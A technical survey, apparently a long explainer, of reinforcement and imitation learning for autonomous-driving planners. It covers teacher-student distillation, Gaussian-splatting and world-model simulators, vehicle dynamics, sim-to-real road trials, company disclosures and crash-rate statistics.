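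| Planner | Input | Navtest | Navhard | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | – | 94.8 | – | – |
| PDM-Closed | exact positions | 89.1 | 56.6 | – |
| DriveRL (teacher) | exact positions | 95.8 | 55.6 | – |
| DrivoR-Scale | cameras | 94.6 | 54.6 | 38.1 |
| DriveZero | cameras | 94.8 | 51.5 | 39.4 |
| DriveZero-Scale | cameras | 95.3 | 57.1 | 46.6 |

DriveZero-Scale outscores the human driver on navtest only because it makes more progress, scoring 92.5 on that measure against the human's 87.5. It scores 99.2 for avoiding collisions, while the human scores 100, a difference equivalent to about 97 collisions in the 12,146 scenes.

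DriveZero-Scale also beats its teacher on navhard, despite having less information. A likely reason is that its scoring network learned the kind of formula the benchmark uses. The teacher never had this training and did particularly badly on one of the comfort measures.

The most informative experiment compared three sets of paths for a smaller version of the student to copy. Human paths gave a navtest score of 93.92, and the teacher's paths gave a slightly lower 93.61. Adding paths that the teacher generated for the same scenes with different destinations raised the score to 94.41. Recordings of human driving can't provide these extra paths, so the experiment supports using a simulated teacher. It doesn't show that the teacher has to be trained with reinforcement learning, because a rule-based planner could generate such paths too.

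The student's main weakness is that it never drives during training. The basic version copies the teacher only from positions that human drivers reached, which brings back compounding errors. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a teacher's answers are most useful in situations the student itself gets into.

The HUGSIM results fit this explanation. DriveZero-Scale has the best score in the table but completes only 54.5% of the route on average. Training on the extra scenes, which start away from the recorded path, raised the student's score by 7.2 points on HUGSIM but by only 0.5 on navtest. However, HUGSIM and the extra scenes use the same rendering technique, so some of the gain may come from the student's familiarity with that technique's visual flaws.

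### Hazards that only the teacher can detect

A teacher can also be too well informed. Let $o$ be the student's camera image and $s$ the true situation. The best possible copy of the teacher is an average over every situation that would produce the same image:

$$\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid o)=\sum_s P(s\mid o)\;\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a\mid s)$$

Suppose one in every thousand parked vans hides a child. The teacher has the child's exact position, so it brakes for that van and passes the other 999 at full speed. The student's images look the same whether or not a child is there, so it learns to pass at full speed 99.9% of the time. A careful driver would slow down a little for every van, but the teacher never does this, so the student has no example to copy. Reinforcement learning on the student's own observations could teach it to slow down, because the student would sometimes hit the child in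 simulation.

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, measured the effect of such differences in CARLA. Their original teacher was a rule-based planner called PDM-Lite, which reacted to road users that the student's cameras couldn't see and drove with very small safety margins because it had exact speeds. The researchers changed it in several ways:

- It ignores road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, and the limits of that view depend on the weather and time of day.
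- It brakes near visible hazards, even if a precise calculation predicts no collision.
- It drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain.
- When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the other vehicles as larger than they are.

They then trained the same student on the same amount of data from each teacher. On Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about 2 km, the student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100. On Bench2Drive, whose routes are only about 150 metres long, it rose from 83.6 to 84.9. The teacher drove about as well as before, so the improvement came from giving the student an example it could follow.

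The student also received only a single target point, while the teacher had the whole route. It sometimes steered straight at a point in the next lane despite traffic in between. Giving it three points and changing how the network used them raised the Longest6 score to 42.1. With more data and better sensors, the best version reached 62, compared with 73 for the teacher.

However, the student scored only 4.0 on routes averaging 12 km in a town left out of its training, while PDM-Lite scored 58.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap between student and teacher to behaviour cloning and suggest DAgger or reinforcement learning as the next step.

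They leave open whether the result applies to learned teachers, but DriveZero has at least one similar mismatch. Its teacher receives 0.8 seconds of everyone's movements, while its student receives images from a single moment. One image can show a car's brake lights but not directly how fast the car is moving. With a learned teacher, a quite simple remedy could be to remove whatever the student couldn't detect from the teacher's input and train it again. The teacher would then have to learn for itself how fast to pass a parked van.

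### Practising on simplified images

The student can practise for itself if the images are simple enough to render quickly. Gigapixel, which Rowe and colleagues made by adding a renderer to PufferDrive, draws the view from the car using boxes for road users, thin strips for lane lines and small spheres for traffic lights. It runs at 50,000 agent-steps per second on one GPU, about a twenty-sixth of TerraZero's speed without images.

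Even at this speed, reinforcement learning with a large camera-based network takes too much computation, because every practice step requires a pass through the network. Rowe and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning only for a small object-level teacher, which they trained in self-play with a method adapted from Gigaflow. They then used DAgger to train the camera-based network as the student. The student controls every vehicle in the scene, so the situations it encounters result from its own driving. In each situation, the program copies the simulated world, the teacher drives every vehicle in the copy for a few seconds, and the student learns to match the resulting paths.

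The last step replaces the simple images with real ones. The researchers take recorded scenes with labelled objects and draw the box version of each. They then leave the path-planning part of the network unchanged and retrain only the vision part, so that a real photograph produces nearly the same internal signals as its box version.

On HUGSIM, a planner that outputs a single path scored 33.2 with this method, compared with 20.7 for the same design trained on human driving. A stronger design that chooses between several paths improved only from 35.7 to 38.5. DriveZero's student scored 39.4 without any practice of its own. The two systems use different vision networks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the practice helped, but its benefit was too small to make up for the other differences.

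A planner trained on simple images that show the world as boxes can't learn to use anything the boxes leave out, such as indicators, wet roads or a pedestrian looking at a phone. Adding better vision after training doesn't help if the planner has never learned what these cues mean. However, the simple images are equally accurate from every position, so the planner can drift onto the pavement and practise getting back.

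### Rebuilding recorded drives with Gaussian splatting

3D Gaussian splatting makes it possible to practise in a realistic copy of a street. It represents a scene as a large number of soft, coloured blobs, each with a position, size, orientation, opacity and a colour that can change with the viewing angle. To draw an image, the program projects the blobs onto the camera's view and blends them from front to back. The colour of a pixel is

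$$c=\sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

where $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.6, it contributes 60% of the colour. A second blob with an opacity of 0.5 gets half of the remaining 40%, which leaves 20% for whatever lies behind.

The program starts with camera images and lidar points from a real drive, then adjusts the blobs until the images rendered from them match the recorded ones. It fits moving vehicles separately from the background, so engineers can later move or remove them. Rendering is fast enough for a policy to drive through the scene in real time and receive new images as it goes.

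In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used such scenes for reinforcement learning. They selected 4,305 risky moments from 2,000 hours of human driving, rebuilt each one, and kept 337 for testing. They first trained their planner to recognise objects and lanes, then to imitate human drivers. Finally, they trained it in the rebuilt scenes with PPO, with one imitation update for every four reinforcement learning updates. The reward penalised collisions and straying too far from the human driver's path.

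The RAD planner crashed in about 30 of the 337 test scenes. The best rival trained by imitation crashed in about 91, hence the claim that RAD had a third as many collisions. A fairer comparison is with a version of RAD whose final training stage used only imitation, which crashed in about 77. With only reinforcement learning in that stage, RAD crashed in about 48, so combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

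Standard PPO wasn't enough, though. Gao and colleagues also added hand-written hints that make the planner more likely to brake when a collision is ahead or steer away from an obstacle at the side. Without these hints, the planner crashed in about 84 scenes, slightly more than with imitation alone.

One of the hints, which is to accelerate if another vehicle hits the car from behind, shows the danger of practising with replayed traffic. In a replay, the driver behind never brakes, so speeding up may be the only escape. On a real road, that driver would usually brake, and speeding up could cause a crash ahead. *Apollo World* (2026) indicates how common such artificial crashes are. In its simulations of ordinary driving, 92.3% of scenes passed without a collision when traffic followed the recording, and 98.9% did when it reacted to the car. Reactive traffic eliminated about 87% of the collisions.

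### World Engine and the 45% reduction in collisions

*World Engine* (2026), a project of the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and others, concentrates on situations that a planner already handles badly. It begins with a camera-based planner trained by imitation and runs it through recorded scenes in a simple object-level simulator. Whenever the planner crashes or leaves the road, the system rebuilds the scene with Gaussian splatting. A second model then generates variations in how the other vehicles behave, such as a car that cuts in more sharply, and the planner practises on them. The training objective is

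$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t-\lambda\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

The KL term measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the original one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that change is penalised. The penalty makes the planner less likely to lose its ordinary driving skills while it trains on rare dangers.

In a public version built on nuPlan, the researchers tested the method on 288 rare four-second scenes. The planner completed 88.9% of them without crashing or leaving the road, up from 73.7%. Further training on recordings of rare scenes left the rate almost unchanged, at 73.4%. Training on generated scenes that the planner couldn't influence raised it to 87.2%, but progress fell by almost a third, so the planner became safer largely by driving slowly. It kept its original progress when it practised interactively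 in varied traffic.

The researchers then applied the method to Huawei's driving system, which had already learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving. They tested the result on the production computer with simulated sensor data, in scenarios of about 20 seconds. The widely quoted reduction of about 45% comes from one of six measures:

| Test scenarios | Number | Event | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
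| Rare cut-ins | 643 | collision with a vehicle cutting in | 45.5% |
| Rare cut-ins | 643 | too little time to a possible collision | 13.4% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 15.8% |
| Rare interactions | 1,206 | collision at an intersection | 24.1% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | collision with a moving object | 13.2% |
| Common driving | 10,986 | collision with a stationary object | 20.0% |

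On the project's web page, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that collision rates fell by 45.5%, but that figure is for one measure, and the other collision measures fell by only 13% to 24%. The percentages also don't show how many crashes there were. A drop of about 45% could be from 110 crashes to 60 or from 11 to 6, and the smaller drop could easily be luck. Still, all six measures improved, including those for common driving, which makes it more likely that the benefit is real.

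The road test covered about 200 km in Shanghai, with two daytime runs on a 65 km route of urban motorways and elevated roads and one night run on 70 km of town streets. The improved planner needed no interventions and the original needed one, after it accelerated towards a car that was merging into its lane. This is weak evidence about safety, because if both planners needed one intervention per 200 km on average, each would still have about a 37% chance of completing the test without one.

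### Leaving the recorded path

A reconstruction only has to match the images the original car recorded. From a different position, the camera may face the side of a parked van that the original car never filmed, and the blobs there can appear as streaks or fog. *World Engine* lists this among its main limitations, because the planner may learn from the flaws in the image instead of the traffic.

Researchers mostly deal with this by keeping the car close to the recorded path. RAD's simulator ends the attempt when the car strays too far, since the images become too noisy to learn from. Tian and colleagues let their simulated cars end up at most 2 metres to either side of the human's path. They also reject reconstructions whose image quality is below a set threshold and mix in real images during training.

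These limits remove much of the reason for using reinforcement learning. A policy kept within 2 metres of the human's path can practise braking, timing and small corrections, but it can't learn much about swerving into the next lane to avoid a crash, because a lane change moves a car about 3.5 metres sideways.

Imitation learning can also benefit from this narrow strip. Tian and colleagues used either PDM-Closed or a method that looks up suitable human paths to generate demonstrations of how to continue from each shifted position. Training on these scenes as well raised the navhard scores of several existing planners by up to 8.6 points, without any trial and error by the planners.

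### Generating the sensor data with a learned world model

A learned world model is a neural network that takes the recent sensor data and the car's next action and generates the sensor data that should follow. The simulated drive does not have to stay close to a fixed recording. In the notation of the merging problem, the model replaces both the transition function $T$ and the observation function $O$. Waymo introduced such a model in February 2026.

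*Learning to Drive from a World Model*, from the driver-assistance company comma.ai, describes policies that were trained in a learned simulator of this kind and now drive real cars through the company's openpilot software. The company also built a simpler simulator that shifts and warps recorded images to show the view from a new position. Comma.ai prefers the world model as the more general method, because it improves with more computation.

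*Raw2Drive* (Yang, Jia and colleagues) used world models to apply reinforcement learning to raw sensor data in CARLA. Earlier reinforcement learning planners had mostly relied on privileged observations.

World models are trained mostly on careful human driving, which contains very few crashes. When a policy steers towards a parked car, the model may therefore generate a future in which the car fades away or the road is clear. This matters especially for reinforcement learning, because the policy then gets a good reward for a dangerous action and learns to repeat it. Some researchers add simulated crashes to the training data for this reason. A Gaussian splatting simulator is safer in this respect because it calculates collisions from the positions of the objects, not from the generated image.

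### Realism against the number of trials

More realistic training leaves room for far fewer trials:

| Training run | What the policy receives | Amount of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | exact positions | 1 trillion steps |
| DriveRL | exact positions | about 52 billion steps |
| *Argus* | simplified camera views | 60 billion steps |
| *World Engine*, nuPlan version | realistic images | 31,508 selected frames |
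| *World Engine*, Huawei version | realistic sensor data | 1 million clips |

The rows use different units, and the *World Engine* frames include only the most useful moments. Even so, DriveRL had more than a million times as many steps as the nuPlan version of *World Engine* had frames. A policy can't learn to drive from scratch with so few examples, so RAD and *World Engine* both start from planners already trained by imitation.

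Besides the number of trials, instability can limit training. *World Engine* reports only one round of practice on the planner's failures, although the obvious next step would be to find the new failures and repeat the process. With the 58-million-parameter planner in the nuPlan version, further rounds tended to make the driving unstable, probably because the network was too small to learn new corrections without damaging what it had already learned.

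## Transfer to real vehicles: dynamics, road trials and commercial use

Even a policy that recognises everything around it can drive badly if the real car responds to steering and braking differently from the simulated one. Aradi gave simplified vehicle physics as one of two reasons for doubting that simulator-trained policies would transfer.

### From the bicycle model to nine degrees of freedom

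The simplest vehicle model in common use is the kinematic bicycle. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another, and assumes that the tyres roll exactly where they point. A car with speed $v$, steering angle $\delta$ and wheelbase $L$ (the distance between its axles) then moves according to

$$\dot x = v\cos\psi,\qquad \dot y = v\sin\psi,\qquad \dot\psi=\frac{v}{L}\tan\delta$$

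where $x$ and $y$ give its position, $\psi$ is its heading, and a dot means rate of change. With the steering held still, the car follows a circle of radius $L/\tan\delta$ at any speed.

Real tyres slip sideways in a bend, and the slip grows as the bend gets tighter or the car goes faster. According to Aradi, the kinematic model is good enough only on a dry road and up to a lateral acceleration of about 0.5 g. Ordinary driving stays well below that limit, and cornering that hard would alarm most passengers. At 50 km/h, a car reaches 0.5 g in a bend with a radius of about 39 metres.

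Emergency manoeuvres, however, can exceed 0.5 g, the limit up to which the vehicle model can be trusted. A car that stays within that limit needs at least 1.7 seconds to move 3.5 metres into the next lane and straighten up, and at 100 km/h it travels 47 metres in that time. Swerving around a closer obstacle would exceed the limit. On a wet or icy road, tyres lose grip well below 0.5 g, so a policy could learn swerves in the simulator that a real car can't perform.

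The next step up has three degrees of freedom, namely forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate (how fast the car is turning). It calculates them from the forces on the tyres. Fehér (2023), in *Reinforcement learning-based motion planning methods*, a thesis that Aradi supervised, gives the equation for turning as

$$I\,\ddot\psi = l_f F_f - l_r F_r$$

Here $F_f$ and $F_r$ are the sideways forces at the front and rear axles, $l_f$ and $l_r$ are the distances from the axles to the centre of gravity, and $I$ is the car's resistance to turning. When the front tyres reach their limit, $F_f$ stops growing and the car runs wide, however far the policy turns the wheel. Simple versions of the model don't reproduce this because their tyre force keeps rising in proportion to the slip. Fehér used a more realistic tyre curve called the Magic Formula, in which the force rises and then levels off.

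A model with nine degrees of freedom adds the roll and pitch of the body and the speed of each wheel. It can therefore calculate how weight shifts to the outer wheels in a bend, which changes the grip of every tyre.

Aradi estimates that the three-degree-of-freedom model takes 10 to 50 times as much computation as the kinematic one, and the nine-degree-of-freedom model with realistic tyres takes 100 to 300 times as much. One reason is that tyre forces change quickly, so the simulation needs short time steps. Fehér's wheel model needs steps of about a millisecond, which would turn each 0.3-second step in Gigaflow into about 300 steps. The first version of Fehér's model, written in Python, was too slow for training, so Fehér rewrote it in C, which made it about ten times faster.

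These multiples apply only to the vehicle model, not to the whole training run. Suppose the kinematic model accounts for 5% of a run's computation. Switching to three degrees of freedom would then multiply the run's total computation by 1.5 to 3.5, and switching to nine would multiply it by 6 to 16. At worst, a run that costs $8,000 would then cost about $128,000, which a carmaker could easily afford. Getting the parameters right is harder, because tyre wear, passengers, temperature and the road surface all change how the same car behaves.

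### Delay and tracking error

Much of the difficulty in moving a policy to a real car arises between the steering command and the wheels. A simulator often turns the wheels as soon as the policy issues a command, while a real steering motor takes time. Suppose the car is 20 cm left of the lane centre and the policy steers right. At the next decision the wheels have not yet responded, so the policy steers further right. When the wheels do respond, the correction is too large, the car crosses the centre and the policy steers left. A policy that drives straight in simulation can therefore weave on a real road.

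Formally, the delayed commands are part of the state, but the policy doesn't observe them. Engineers can add the policy's most recent commands to the observation and simulate the delay in training. They can also have the controller compensate for the delay. Fehér trained in a simulator without delays and compensated on the real car by measuring the steering error at a point ahead of the vehicle, further ahead at higher speeds.

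Even without delay, the car never follows the intended path exactly. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, bound the resulting sideways error. If the curvature of the car's path (one divided by its radius) is wrong by $\varepsilon$ for $T$ seconds and nothing corrects it, the car ends up off its path by up to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon\,(vT)^2$$

A curvature error of 0.005 per metre, held for two seconds, puts the car 17 cm off its path at 15 km/h but 1.9 metres off at 50 km/h. Because this deviation grows with the square of the speed, a successful trial at walking or cycling pace is poor evidence about control on a city road.

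### Preparing a policy for an unknown car

Domain randomisation trains the policy on a different simulated car in each episode, drawing properties such as mass, tyre grip and steering delay at random from a range. The policy has to learn to cope with all of these variations. If the real car's properties fall within the range, it will resemble the cars the policy was trained on.

The drawback is that the policy has to compromise. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, prove a lower limit on the resulting loss. Suppose a car approaches a queue and its observations are the same on dry tarmac and on ice. Braking late is better by $\delta$ on the dry road, and braking early is better by $\delta$ on the ice. If the policy brakes late with probability $p$, its expected loss is $(1-p)\delta$ on the dry road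 and $p\delta$ on the ice. At least one of these is always $\delta/2$ or more, however long the policy trains. In practice, a crash on ice is far worse than a slow approach on a dry road, so the policy would probably learn to brake early everywhere. Han and Feng also warn that a very wide range of conditions can make training unstable, and that randomisation gives no explicit safety guarantee.

A policy that receives the car's properties as an extra input can adapt to them instead of using one compromise for every car. Wheelbase and length are easy to supply, but grip isn't, so Han and Feng train a second network to estimate the current conditions from the car's recent movements. Their method also learns the range of possible outcomes of an action instead of only the average. The car can therefore plan for a bad outcome while the estimate is poor and drive less cautiously once it improves.

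This should work well for properties that constantly affect how the car drives, such as a heavy load or a slow steering motor. It is less convincing for grip, because in gentle driving a car responds almost identically on dry and slippery roads. There may be nothing to learn from until the car brakes hard, when misjudging grip is dangerous.

The most common remedy in the road trials below is to stop the policy from controlling the steering and pedals directly. In Sim2Real-AD, the policy outputs a curvature $\kappa$ and a target speed. A conventional controller then calculates the steering angle as $\arctan(L\kappa)$ and adjusts the throttle and brake until the speed matches. To drive round a 20-metre circle, the default car in CARLA has to steer 8.2°, while the longer Ford van in the trial needs 10.4°. If the policy had output the car's steering angle, the van would have followed a circle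 of more than 25 metres. Adapting the system to the van took about 30 minutes of calibration, with no further training.

*REAP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for parking. Its policy chooses a speed and steering angle, which the program converts into a short path for the car's own controller.

This arrangement also has a drawback. In CARLA, the policy in Sim2Real-AD completed 57% of its test routes when it controlled the simulated car directly, but 37% when its commands went through the controller, even though its observations were exact in both cases. Huang and colleagues explain that the controller can't reproduce the fine manoeuvres the policy had learned. The comparison is rough because it covers only ten routes, and only one trained policy was tested with the controller.

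*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, by As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026), shows that a simulator-trained policy can forget how to do its task when it continues to learn on hardware, so finishing its training in a real car could be risky. The critic was trained on the simulator's physics, so it overestimates the value of some actions in the real world. The policy shifts towards those actions, which lead to less familiar situations where the critic is even less accurate.

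In more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a remote-controlled race car, the researchers found that they could prevent this by keeping the old simulator data, updating the critic several times for each policy update, and changing the policy slowly. But a person had to reset the robot after every attempt, and the race car's attempts lasted only about four seconds. Training a full-size car in traffic would also mean accepting the mistakes it makes while learning.

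### Trials on real vehicles

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall and colleagues at the British start-up Wayve trained a full policy on the road. An untrained network drove a small electric car on a 250-metre stretch of road, using images from one camera. The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took over. The network learned to follow the lane in a handful of attempts.

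Lane following on an empty road is unusually well suited to training on a real car, because each mistake is obvious within seconds and does almost no harm. The motorway agent in Aradi's survey needed 300,000 episodes. At one minute per episode, that would take a real car 208 days of continuous driving, and a safety driver would have to prevent a crash in many of the episodes.

In *Simulation-based reinforcement learning for real-world autonomous driving* (2020), Osiński and colleagues trained a policy in the CARLA simulator and used it to drive a full-size car. The policy took as input a single camera image and a copy of it in which a second network had labelled each pixel as road, vehicle and so on. The labelled copy looks much the same in simulation and reality, and only the labelling network needed real images for training.

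Later trials have covered more tasks, but most of them are still small:

| Trial | Vehicle and setting | Speed | Amount of driving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehér | Smart Fortwo, empty proving ground in Hungary | 20 to 40 km/h | single manoeuvres | average error of 0.31 m in the hardest one |
| Huang and colleagues | Ford E-Transit van, two streets in Madison, Wisconsin | up to 15 km/h | 60 short trials | 49 successes |
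| Li and colleagues | car at five parking sites | parking speed | 100 attempts | 71 successes, 17 collisions |
| *World Engine* | car with Huawei's driving system, public roads in Shanghai | with the traffic | about 200 km | no interventions |

The first two trials in the table used policies trained from scratch in simulation. REAP mixed reinforcement learning with imitation of a rule-based planner, and *World Engine* refined a planner that had already learned from human driving.

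### Planning a path on the proving ground

Fehér's planner makes one decision per manoeuvre. Given the car's current position and a target position and heading, the network places two intermediate points, and the program draws a smooth curve through them. In training, a simulated car with realistic tyres drives along the curve, and the reward depends on how closely it follows the path and how much its tyres slip. The critic learns to predict that reward, so a low prediction can also indicate in advance that a path will be hard to drive. In test episodes, its predictions were close to the actual rewards.

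In the hardest real manoeuvre, the car moved 7.5 metres sideways over 47 metres at 40 km/h. Fehér gives the peak lateral acceleration as about 0.5 m/s², which is too low, because moving that far sideways in 4.2 seconds takes at least 1.7 m/s². Even 1.7 m/s² is only 0.17 g, so the simplest vehicle model would have been adequate. There were no obstacles, and each speed needed its own policy, which took 8 to 22 hours to train.

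In a later, more demanding test, a BMW M2 drove a standard double lane change, swerving around cones into a neighbouring lane and back. Fehér trained the planner with domain randomisation, used a model predictive controller to follow its path, and reports that it performed better than human drivers. A third planner could avoid a pedestrian who walks into the road, but Fehér tested it only in simulation.

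These are good examples of using reinforcement learning for a small part of a conventional system. The policy generates the shape of a path almost instantly, and standard controllers keep the car on it.

### Sim2Real-AD: a delivery van in Madison

The policy in Sim2Real-AD has a much wider task, because it drives continuously and responds to camera images. The van carries three lidars, a radar and seven cameras, but the policy's view of the road comes from one front camera. A standard network labels the pixels, and the program projects them onto a flat map of the area around the van. The policy also receives a route recorded in advance by GPS. The whole process takes about 27 milliseconds, not counting image capture and sending commands to the van.

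On 23 December 2025, Huang and colleagues tested two policies that differed in their training rewards. For both, a vision-language model had helped to score the driving in simulation. VLM-RL's reward compared each scene with fixed descriptions of a clear road and a collision. DriveVLM-RL's reward could also pick out specific dangers, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead. Neither policy needs the vision-language model in the van. The table shows the number of successes in 20 trials:

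| Task | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another car | 18 | 14 |
| Pass an obstacle in the lane | 16 | 5 |
| Stop at a stop sign, with a pedestrian nearby | 15 | 2 |

The policies used the same van, camera and controller, so the difference in their results suggests that a better reward in simulation can produce better driving on a real road. The absolute figures are less impressive. At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in 4 of DriveVLM-RL's 20 trials, even though the van drove at no more than 15 km/h. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%.

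It is also unclear how much of the stopping came from the policy. When the researchers replayed recorded images through DriveVLM-RL without moving the van, the pedestrian lowered the policy's target speed only from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h. They treat this as a check that the policy reacts at all, because a replay doesn't show what it would do as the van gets closer. But the van also had a safety layer, and the published pseudocode includes an emergency stop for obstacles within a set distance. That layer can't explain all of the stopping, because VLM-RL had it too and still needed the safety driver in 16 of 20 trials.

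The transferred policy did much worse in simulation than on the street. It completed 8 of 30 test drives in the town it had trained in, crashed in 9 and ran a red light in 13. In towns they hadn't seen, both it and the original policy with exact observations completed between 0% and 10% of routes. The real tasks were easier, with one hazard at a time on straight or gently curved roads. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the trial a proof of concept.

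The failure in new towns seems to come from the training rather than the transfer. The policy trained for about 1.5 million steps in one small town, a tiny fraction of the steps used to train DriveRL. A stronger policy might transfer better through the same system. Speed would still be a problem, because the map reaches at most about 20 metres ahead, and a car at 50 km/h covers that in 1.4 seconds.

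### REAP: parking with ten centimetres to spare

Parking avoids many of these difficulties because speeds are low, the physics is simple, and the car can stop at any moment if the situation is unclear. Li and colleagues, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the driving-technology supplier Horizon Robotics, scanned five car parks and rebuilt them with Gaussian splatting for training. One car park has mechanical bays only 2.1 metres wide, which leaves around 10 cm on each side of the test car, which is about 1.9 metres wide.

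The policy works from camera images, but its critic gets an exact map of the obstacles. This makes training more stable, and the critic is not used on the car. At first, the policy also copies a rule-based planner whenever that planner can find a path into the bay. The probability of copying falls gradually to zero. Without this mixed training stage, the policy never parked successfully in simulation.

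REAP trains with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that stores and reuses past experience. The resulting network parked successfully in 83.5% of simulated attempts in standard bays, compared with 51.5% for the same network trained with PPO. The gap is plausible because realistic rendering produces only around 50 images per second, and PPO discards each image after one round of training.

The real car succeeded in 65% to 85% of attempts at the four ordinary sites and in 55% in the mechanical bays. Li and colleagues attribute most of the drop in success rate from simulation to control errors. The tests took place in the same car parks the team had scanned, so the results don't show how the policy would perform in a new one.

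The most useful experiment compared three simulators. The researchers trained the policy in each and then made 20 attempts with the real car in standard bays:

| Simulator | Success in simulation | Success with the real car |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 79.5% | 0% |
| 3D surfaces built from scans | 76.0% | 45% |
| Gaussian splatting | 82.5% | 70% |

The policies performed almost equally well in their own simulators, so the simulated score didn't predict which would work on the car. The CARLA result is consistent with the success of Osiński and colleagues and Sim2Real-AD, because both systems labelled the image before the policy used it. REAP's policy works directly from features of the camera images, so the simulator's artificial look affects it much more.

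In simulation, REAP parked successfully more often than Hybrid A*, an older rule-based planner, but it also collided more often. REAP succeeded in 83.5% of attempts in standard bays and 70% in mechanical ones, and collided in 11.5% and 28.5%. Hybrid A* succeeded in 67.5% and 50% and never collided, though it had a map made in advance, while REAP had only its cameras. A carmaker would probably still prefer Hybrid A* unless another system in the car can catch REAP's mistakes, because a driver can take over after a failed parking attempt, but a collision may damage the car.

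### What companies disclose

None of these trials shows whether reinforcement learning is already used in cars that people can buy or hire. The companies' own documents give only partial information about this.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) is the clearest statement on reinforcement learning from an operator of driverless taxis. It mentions the technique in connection with the onboard layer that checks each path before the car follows it, and with simulation, where Waymo says that realistic reactions from other traffic are essential for "unlocking powerful techniques like Reinforcement Learning". Neither passage explains how Waymo trains the planner itself. Waymo researchers combined imitation with reinforcement learning in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), but that research paper doesn't show what the taxis use now.

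Waymo also describes an AI "Critic" used to identify bad driving in simulation and on the road. It is different from the critic in PPO, which only estimates future reward. Waymo's Critic could in principle supply a reward for training, but the company presents it as a way to find problems and measure driving quality.

NVIDIA has published more about its Alpamayo models, which produce a written explanation and a path. Its paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as a final training stage after imitation. This stage rewards the model for, among other things, sound reasoning and choosing a path that matches its explanation. NVIDIA reports testing the system on city streets, though what a carmaker eventually sells may differ from the research model.

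Outsiders can't easily check what the final stage contributes. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which borrows its title from Kendall and colleagues, notes that NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 1 but not its 80,000 hours of training data or its training recipe. KE:SAI, the lab behind *LEAD*, trained a much smaller planner, with 68 million parameters, purely by imitation on about 1,800 hours of public driving data. Training took less than a day on eight GPUs, and the planner scored higher than both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in the closed-loop simulator AlpaSim.

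The models differ in too many ways for this result to be evidence against reinforcement learning, and KE:SAI's planner had also trained on about seven hours of scenes made for AlpaSim. But the result shows that a company's use of reinforcement learning is weak evidence that its planner needs it. A well-designed imitation planner is harder to beat than many of the baselines in reinforcement learning papers.

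Among Chinese companies, Xiaomi describes training DriveRL from scratch with reinforcement learning before trying it in real traffic, while Huawei's *World Engine* describes a system that first learned from human driving and was then trained with reinforcement learning. Comma.ai's openpilot, which drivers can install in their own cars, falls between imitation and reinforcement learning. Its policy is trained in a simulator, including on situations caused by its own mistakes, but it learns to match a path that the training system supplies, which makes it closer to DAgger than to learning from a reward.

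The published evidence for vehicles on public roads therefore favours refining a planner that has already learned from recorded human driving over training one from scratch. The reasons are mostly practical. Such a planner has less to learn in slow, realistic simulators, and if the extra training makes its driving worse, the company can return to the previous version.

### Why a fleet's record can't settle the question

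It is tempting to point at a successful driverless fleet and conclude that reinforcement learning works, or to point at a crash and conclude the opposite. But a crash record measures the whole vehicle. In simplified form,

$$\text{crashes per km}=\text{dangerous plans per km}\times\text{share that the other safeguards miss}$$

Suppose one fleet's planner produces a dangerous plan every 1,000 km and its safeguards miss 1% of them. Another fleet's planner produces one every 10,000 km, but its safeguards miss 10%. Both fleets crash once every 100,000 km, so an outsider with only the crash figures couldn't tell that the second planner produces dangerous plans a tenth as often.

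Sensors, maps, weather limits and the choice of streets also affect a vehicle's safety record. Companies usually change several of these at once, so a drop in the crash rate after a software update doesn't show which change helped. If reinforcement learning trained part of the safeguards as well as the planner, it would affect the record through both.

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a company would have to run the same planner with and without its reinforcement learning stage, on identical cars in the same streets over the same weeks. It would assign the two versions at random and count dangerous plans as well as crashes, because crashes are rare. The comparison of Huawei's original and improved planners is the closest published test, but it was done almost entirely in simulation. Operators with large fleets could run this test on the road, and may well have done so, but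 they haven't published the results.

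## Estimating crash risk from road miles and simulation

Passengers and regulators mostly want to know how often an automated car will hurt someone. Serious crashes are so rare per mile that even a large fleet needs years to measure their rate. Simulation is much faster, but the accuracy of a simulated crash rate depends on how closely the simulator matches real driving.

### How many miles without a death?

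Let $\lambda$ be the average number of deaths per mile. If the risk is the same on every mile, the probability of driving $n$ miles without a death is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a car drives $n$ miles without an event, its event rate is below about $3/n$ per mile with 95% confidence, because a car with a higher rate would drive that far without one less than 5% of the time.

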